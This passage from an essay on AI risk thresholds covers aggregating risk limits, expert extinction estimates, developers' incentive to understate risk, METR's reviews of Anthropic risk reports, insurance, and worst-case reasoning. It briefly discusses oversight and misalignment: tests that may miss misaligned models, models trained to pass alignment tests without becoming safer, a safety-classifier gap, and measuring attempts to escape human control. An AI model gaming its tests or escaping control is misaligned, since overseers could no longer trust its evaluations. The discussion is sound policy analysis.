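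A single limit on total risk would avoid the waste. Either set of safeguards brings the combined chance of an attack down to 1.5 in 10,000, so a company that only had to meet that total could choose the cheaper one. If both attacks threaten the same people, this leaves nobody worse off. The two cities are different because protecting one does nothing for the residents of the other. Equal protection and equal prices conflict most when different people face each hazard. Many of the worst AI hazards threaten nearly everyone, so the conflict should often be milder for those hazards.

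Other industries already trade risks against each other in this way. Ziosi and colleagues describe a principle called "globally at least equivalent", under which a risk may be acceptable if the organization has reduced other risks by at least as much. AI companies mostly judge each risk separately, and no agreed method exists for adding them up. It is also unclear whether a single unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable. Deaths from different causes are simple to add up once someone has estimated them, but nobody has a good way to add deaths to privacy violations or a loss of public trust.

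The total risk that separate limits allow also depends on how a company divides its risks into categories. If it allows a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster in each of three categories, the total can reach about 3 in 10,000. Splitting biological attacks into viruses, bacteria and toxins makes five categories and raises the permitted total to about 5 in 10,000, although no model has become safer. American regulators of rocket launches used to have separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast. According to Koessler and colleagues, they replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million, which left the total about the same. An AI regulator who adds a category should tighten the limits on the others, or set a limit on the total first.

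Extremely expensive safeguards raise another problem, because the cost of one affects whether the next is worth buying. The American Economic Association summarizes work by Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck, who argue that governments should consider all potential catastrophes together, since each one affects how much it makes sense to pay to prevent the others. Jones's earlier formula, which scores a year of life at consumption c as 7 − 1/c, can illustrate this. Suppose there are five independent hazards, each with a one-time 3 percent chance of killing everyone, and eliminating any one of them costs 10 percent of today's consumption every year:

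| Hazards eliminated | Consumption left | Chance of surviving the rest | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 86% | 5.15 |
| One | 90% | 89% | 5.21 |
| Two | 80% | 91% | 5.25 |
| Three | 70% | 94% | 5.24 |
| Four | 60% | 97% | 5.17 |
| Five | 50% | 100% | 5.00 |

Eliminating any one hazard is worth its cost, but eliminating all five is worse than doing nothing. A regulator who assessed each hazard separately would approve eliminating all five. This problem matters only when safeguards take a large share of people's income. Even the river city's $50 billion is less than 0.2 percent of American output, so for most AI rules a regulator can safely use the same price each time.

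Companies would also have to be consistent with each other. Ziosi and colleagues report that some developers treat a capability threshold as a signal to stop, while others treat it as a signal to add particular safeguards. If terrorists can switch to a careless rival's model, the careful company's precautions add very little safety and cost a lot per life saved.

### Should AI rules wait until other rules are consistent?

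An AI company might object that a government which spends $165 million per life on trains and under $1 million per life on some car safety rules has no right to demand consistency from anyone else. It could add that the government should fund the cheap road safety measures first.

The objection has some force if AI safeguards and road safety compete for the same public money. If a government has $1 billion to spend and can save lives for $2 million each on the roads or $10 million each through AI safeguards, it should start with the roads. But when AI companies pay for the safeguards, postponing an AI rule doesn't free up public money for road safety. A safeguard that saves lives for $5 million each is worth having whether or not Congress overspent on trains.

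The wait could also be very long. John Morrall published his table of widely varying costs per life saved in 1986, and large differences remain 40 years later. If a government delays a safeguard that would cut the yearly chance of a million deaths by 1 in 10,000, each decade of delay leads to 1,000 more deaths on average.

Consistency is also easier at the start. HSE advises against building homes near dangerous chemical plants more readily than it demands changes where homes already exist, because refusing permission is much cheaper. Similarly, AI regulators have few old rules to defend and can ask what a safeguard costs per life saved before companies have built their systems around a particular limit. But they would also have to reject safeguards that cost too much. A regulator who values a life at $12 million and therefore requires a safeguard costing $5 million per life saved should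 normally reject one costing $56 million.

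## How can a limit be applied when the risk is so hard to estimate, and who should set it?

A limit on risk works only if somebody can tell whether a model exceeds it. Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe range from zero to near certainty, partly because people disagree and partly because they are estimating different things.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts how likely each of 24 kinds of AI risk was to cause a catastrophe between late 2025 and late 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. On average, the experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if organizations carried on as before. Even with practical safeguards, they gave all 24 more than a 5 percent chance.

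A "catastrophe" in this study could be more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable harm to something intangible, such as democracy. At $14.2 million per life, a million deaths are as bad as losing $14.2 trillion, which is 142 times the financial threshold. An expert who answered 6 percent may have been thinking of a cyberattack on banks that killed nobody. The categories also overlap, since a biological weapon designed with AI could count under both "weapons" and "dangerous capabilities", so the 24 probabilities can't simply be added up. Saeri and colleagues warn that their figures summarize what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies.

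Estimates of extinction risk vary even more. Axios's *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* and mathematician Sergiu Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) report several personal estimates from people who have worked at AI companies. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the results of a 2023 survey of AI researchers, and Saeri and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament.

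| Who | What they estimated | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Extinction | Three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Extinction | Not stated | About 50% |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated | 25% |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Extinction | Ten years | Over 10% |
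| 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction, or disempowerment that is as permanent and severe | Not stated | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | Extinction | This century | About 3% |

Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He gave his figure in September 2026 while defending a colleague who had resigned in protest. The figure is his personal judgment about where AI is heading, not a measurement of any existing model. Axios notes that people inside an AI company can use "10 percent" as shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

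The survey includes skeptics, with half of the researchers putting the existential risk from AI at 5 percent or less. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that individual answers ranged from 0 to 100 percent. Kauk also asked 241 language models, which typically answered about 10 percent. Their answers add little evidence because the models learned from what people have written on the subject. Giving the models more time to reason barely changed their estimates but made them less certain.

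The answers depend heavily on who is asked and how the question is worded. AI researchers answered one question with 16.2 percent, while people at a public event at Harvard averaged 50.5 percent on nearly the same question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a survey in which the median forecast differed by more than 69 years depending on whether the question was about automating labor or about machines that can do most human jobs. It adds that experts have no track record of predicting such advanced AI, so nobody can check whose estimates deserve more trust.

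### Does the risk or the price matter more?

A tenfold error in the estimated risk distorts a decision about a safeguard as much as a tenfold error in the value assigned to a life, but people disagree much more about the risk.

Suppose a safeguard costs Americans $1 billion a year and removes 1 percent of whatever extinction risk AI poses that year:

| Yearly chance of extinction | Who might believe this | American lives saved per year | Cost per life saved |
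|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Hubinger, if the risk is the same every year | 33,000 | $30,000 |
| 1 in 2,500 | The tournament's forecasters, on the same assumption | 1,320 | $760,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | A skeptic who won't quite say zero | 3.3 | $300 million |

Hubinger and the forecasters should want the safeguard even if a life is worth only $1 million, as some cheap car safety rules might suggest. The skeptic should reject it even at the $165 million per life that Congress made railroads spend on train protection. Since nobody's decision changes across this 165-fold range, the decision here depends on which risk estimate is used.

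The value placed on a life would matter to someone whose risk estimate fell between about 1 in 3,300 and 1 in 545,000. But federal agencies now nearly agree on that value, so regulators should spend nearly all of their time on an AI rule estimating the risk. That includes estimating the share of the risk that the safeguard removes, which is often as uncertain as the risk itself.

### Passing on paper

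A limit gives developers a reason to report low numbers. Koessler and colleagues count this among the main arguments against risk thresholds.

Suppose a developer must show that the yearly chance of a biological attack with its model's help is below 1 in 10,000. One group tries each year, and to succeed it must get past the model's safeguards, follow the instructions, obtain materials and avoid the police. If the developer's analyst gives these steps probabilities of 10, 10, 20 and 20 percent, the chance of an attack is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 1 in 2,500, and the model fails. If the analyst halves all four, the chance drops to 1 in 40,000 and the model passes. Nobody has good enough data to prove which set of estimates is right.

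Even an honest analyst who knows which answer the company needs may check the high estimates more carefully than the low ones.

Estimates also leave out causes of harm that nobody thought of, a complaint Collman and colleagues made about the companies' safety frameworks. The missing cause can be mundane. According to a blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that for eleven months it had not noticed a gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests. Even a short gap can make an estimate of the risk far too low. If safeguards stop 99 percent of attackers when they work but fail completely for one month a year, about 9 percent of attackers get through instead of 1 percent.

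### METR's review of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's claims that its models pose little risk. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed the claim that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

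That doubt matters more than the agreement. Suppose one in ten models of a certain kind is dangerous, and a set of tests never flags a safe model but misses 80 percent of the dangerous ones. A model that passes still has about an 8 percent chance of being dangerous, only slightly below the 10 percent chance before testing. If the tests missed only 5 percent of dangerous models, a pass would lower the chance to about 0.6 percent. The test report would look much the same in both cases, because the model passed.

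A model's limited capabilities are a good reason to think it is safe, but that reason disappears as models improve. If a company meets a risk limit only because its model is weak, a regulator can't infer whether the next model will meet it. The company should therefore have to say in advance what other evidence of safety it will offer once its models can do serious harm.

### Capability thresholds and safety margins

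Because risk estimates are weak, Koessler and colleagues would use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. American nuclear regulators similarly use risk limits to decide which safety measures a reactor needs. The advantage is that analysts can estimate the risk before anyone knows whose model will be affected, when no particular release depends on the result. The risk threshold would still only inform the choice of capability threshold, not determine it.

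But capabilities are also becoming hard to measure. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's February 2026 claim that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Models already scored near the top of most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion because of its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. It said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence.

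METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time for the models Anthropic had on July 15. But the disagreement now extended to the company's early warning threshold, because the review found it plausible that those models had already crossed it.

A safety margin is a simpler remedy. A regulator who wants to keep a risk below 1 in 10,000 could require an estimate below 1 in 1 million, so that the true risk stays under the limit even if the estimate is a hundred times too low. Even this margin may not be enough. Suppose there is a 99 percent chance that the true risk is 1 in 1 million, and a 1 percent chance that the analysts have misunderstood something and it is 1 in 100. The average risk is then just over 1 in 10,000, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that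 the analysts are wrong. A developer should therefore report a range and an average, not just its best guess. It also shouldn't be allowed to cite uncertainty as a reason to give no number, as EPA did with air pollution.

Margins can also grow too large without anyone noticing. If analysts make five cautious assumptions and each doubles the estimated risk, the result is 32 times too high. Morrall made a similar complaint about federal estimates of cancer risk. It is better to estimate each part as accurately as possible and add one margin at the end, where readers can see it and dispute its size.

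### Estimating each step

Breaking an attack into steps lets researchers test some of them. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND study in which teams of researchers played terrorists planning a biological attack. Access to a language model made little difference to how viable their plans were. This result can replace a guess about the planning step, but only for the models in the study, which are now old. Other steps, such as obtaining the materials and evading the police, need their own studies.

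Multiplying the average chances of success at each step can greatly underestimate the risk when the same people are good at all the steps. Suppose one group in ten is highly skilled and has an 80 percent chance of completing each of four steps, while the other groups have a 10 percent chance at each step. The average chance per step is 17 percent, and multiplying four of those together gives a success rate of 1 group in 1,200. In fact about 1 in 24 succeeds, about 50 times as many, because a skilled group that completes one step will probably complete the rest.

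Jackson and colleagues compare two ways of building such estimates. One works through particular scenarios. The other uses Bayesian networks, diagrams that record how the probability of each event depends on others. With a network, an analyst can include the groups' skill explicitly and update the whole estimate after a new test. Networks suit the problem of the skilled terrorists better, but they need more numbers, and experts find it difficult to supply accurate ones. Neither method helps much with a kind of failure that nobody has included.

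### Outside estimators

Outsiders have less reason to want a low number, and they catch mistakes. METR noticed, for example, that Anthropic had counted one employee's missing answer as a "no" in a survey of only 16 people.

So far, though, the companies have decided what outsiders can see and publish. The October review relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto the review, though it didn't remove anything. METR had much better access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. This is a legitimate concern, but the redactions leave everyone else to take METR's word for conclusions they can't check.

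SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has a small staff, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. Some METR employees also have close social ties to people at AI companies and share a building with some of them. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to step aside. These are good reasons for a law that lets a regulator choose the evaluator and guarantees access, but they don't justify dismissing METR's findings, which have often been unwelcome to Anthropic.

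Even independent auditors would first need a reliable way to measure the risk. The researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but their training may have taught the models to do well on the tests without making them safer. Financial auditors can check a company's books because accountants agree on how to keep them. Cotra worries that people are planning audits of AI risk before comparable standards exist.

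### Asking insurers

In August, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter (2026) proposed in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the US government make insurers estimate the costs of hypothetical AI disasters, as it already does for terrorist attacks. His earlier paper with colleagues quotes one of the government's terrorism scenarios, in which a car bomb containing radioactive cesium explodes at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, with the wind blowing from the southwest. Insurers must estimate what they would pay for damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers.

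Carpenter and colleagues would have one team write scenarios like this for AI and a separate team of underwriters, who price risks for insurers, estimate how likely and how costly each would be. The teams would repeat the process regularly, so that over time they would identify and price more disasters that nobody had imagined before. Separating the teams makes sense because people who have just invented a vivid disaster may find it too easy to believe. Writing out every step could also show that some frightening scenarios are implausible.

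The terrorism exercise is a weaker precedent for AI than it seems, because insurers in the Atlanta scenario assume that the bomb has gone off and estimate only what it would cost them. For AI, the probability is usually harder to estimate than the cost, and underwriters, like everyone else, have no experience of AI takeovers. The exercise would still be worth running for cyberattacks and other disasters that resemble past events.

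Gabriel Weil, a law professor, would go further and require AI developers to carry liability insurance. Insurers would then have a financial reason to estimate the risk accurately, because they would lose their own money if they got it wrong. No other remedy gives anyone such a reason. But an insurer can't lose more than it has. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an epidemic that kills a million people. At $14.2 million per life, the average harm is $14.2 billion a year. An insurer with $50 billion would go bankrupt in the epidemic, so its average loss is only $50 million a year. A premium based on that loss would cover less than half a percent of the average harm. Insurance can therefore help price moderate AI disasters but will badly underprice the worst ones.

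### Planning for the worst

Some people think regulators should concentrate on the worst outcomes when probabilities are this uncertain. The economist Martin Weitzman made the best-known version of the argument in 2009, about climate change. It depends on how quickly disasters become less likely as they get larger. Suppose that a disaster ten times as deadly is either five times or 20 times less likely:

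| Deaths | Yearly chance if five times less likely | Average deaths per year | Yearly chance if 20 times less likely | Average deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 2 | 1 in 20,000 | 0.5 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 25,000 | 4 | 1 in 400,000 | 0.25 |
| 1 million | 1 in 125,000 | 8 | 1 in 8 million | 0.125 |
| 10 million | 1 in 625,000 | 16 | 1 in 160 million | 0.06 |

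If each larger disaster is only five times less likely than the one before it, the largest ones account for most of the expected deaths, and an analyst who ignores them because they are improbable misses most of the risk. Few disasters of any size have happened, so nobody can tell from experience how quickly disasters become rarer as they get larger. Weitzman modeled extreme outcomes that become rarer only slowly as they get worse, and assumed that people would give up almost anything to avoid losing everything. In his model, the expected harm was infinite, and so was the amount that people should pay to reduce the risk.

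The economist William Nordhaus replied that this result holds only under special assumptions about both the probabilities and people's aversion to risk. The infinity seems to come more from the model than from the world. Extinction would kill about eight billion people, a loss of $114 quadrillion at $14.2 million per life, but a one in a trillion chance of that is an expected loss of only $114,000. Giving weight to future generations would raise the figure without making it infinite. Weitzman's argument still shows that a regulator can't ignore extreme outcomes just because they are unlikely, since the expected loss may depend mostly on them.

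Cass Sunstein has defended a different rule, called maximin, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He would use it when nobody can assign probabilities, the worst outcome would be catastrophic, and avoiding it would not require giving up too much. Carpenter and colleagues cite his view that regulators will always face some uncertainty of this kind. They think AI is harder still, because people can't list all the possible outcomes.

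The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1975 that maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, works badly as a general rule. In his example, someone with a dull job in New York is offered a much better one in Chicago but would have to fly there. The worst outcome of going is a plane crash, so maximin requires keeping the dull job, however safe the plane is. The rule also gives no clear answer when every option could end in disaster. For example, releasing a model might help a terrorist start an epidemic, and withholding it might prevent scientists from stopping one.

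Regulators rarely need maximin, because they can usually give at least a rough range for the risk. Averaging already gives bad outcomes a lot of weight. As in the safety margin example, a 1 percent chance that analysts have badly misjudged a risk can make the average a hundred times their best guess. A regulator can act on that average without treating the worst case as certain.

### Who should choose the number?

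More data can't settle how much risk is acceptable. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), researchers from Oxford, the OECD and the Centre for the Governance of AI asked 166 experts in late 2024 whether they agreed with 98 statements about thresholds. The experts generally thought that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. They wanted thresholds that outsiders can verify and governments can enforce, and wanted companies to tell the public when a model exceeds one. They also saw conflicts of interest as a problem, and worried that companies would stay below a threshold by underestimating risks, deliberately or not.

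The survey's participants did not agree on how to justify any particular threshold, which is the hardest part of choosing one. The survey has other limitations. Fewer than half of the 379 people invited took part, and most of the invitations went to an existing OECD network. Participants were not asked directly whether thresholds are a good idea, though some doubted that they are.

Koessler and colleagues call regulators "the most legitimate actors" to define risk thresholds. Setting a threshold involves weighing harms against benefits and deciding how much safeguards may cost and how cautious to be under uncertainty. A company that profits from a model while other people bear much of the risk is poorly placed to make these choices for them. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study saw the same mismatch, rating AI users and the general public as most vulnerable to AI risks, and developers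 and governments as most responsible for reducing them.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute accuse AI developers and AI safety organizations of "safety revisionism", which means keeping the vocabulary of safety engineering, such as "safety case" and "red-teaming", while replacing its demanding methods with vaguer ones. They argue that talk of an arms race and of human extinction has let technologists decide how much risk everyone else must accept. They appeal to Chauncey Starr, the engineer who compared voluntary and involuntary risks and thought that in a democracy, technical experts should measure risks and leave the decision about them to society.

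Khlaaf and West are right that developers have taken over a decision that isn't theirs, since companies currently write their own limits, estimate their own risks and decide whether they have passed. But their account of how older industries chose limits is too favorable, because Spouge and Skjong found that most limits on large accidents came from expert judgment and political compromise. The established methods also assume that engineers can list the ways a system might fail, which Jackson and colleagues say doesn't hold for frontier AI. A developer who applied these methods correctly could still miss a critical failure. Worries about extinction may be justified even when they serve a company's interests.

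Governments also have conflicts of interest. Khlaaf and West write mainly about the American government's hurry to adopt AI for military use, and an official who wants a model for the army may not want to find it too dangerous. This is a reason for a legislature to set the limit in public, and for the agency enforcing it to be separate from those that buy AI. The legislature would also have to say how sure a developer must be that its model meets the limit. Requiring an average estimate below 1 in 10,000 is very different from requiring 95 percent confidence that the true risk is below that level.

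Companies would still do much of the work of estimating the risk, because they know their models best, but they would have to give their evidence to evaluators they didn't choose. Those evaluators would publish a range for the risk. The public can help set the limit, as it did when American nuclear regulators consulted it on their safety goals in the 1980s. People don't need to be able to judge a model's capabilities to say what chance of disaster they would accept in exchange for a cure for cancer.
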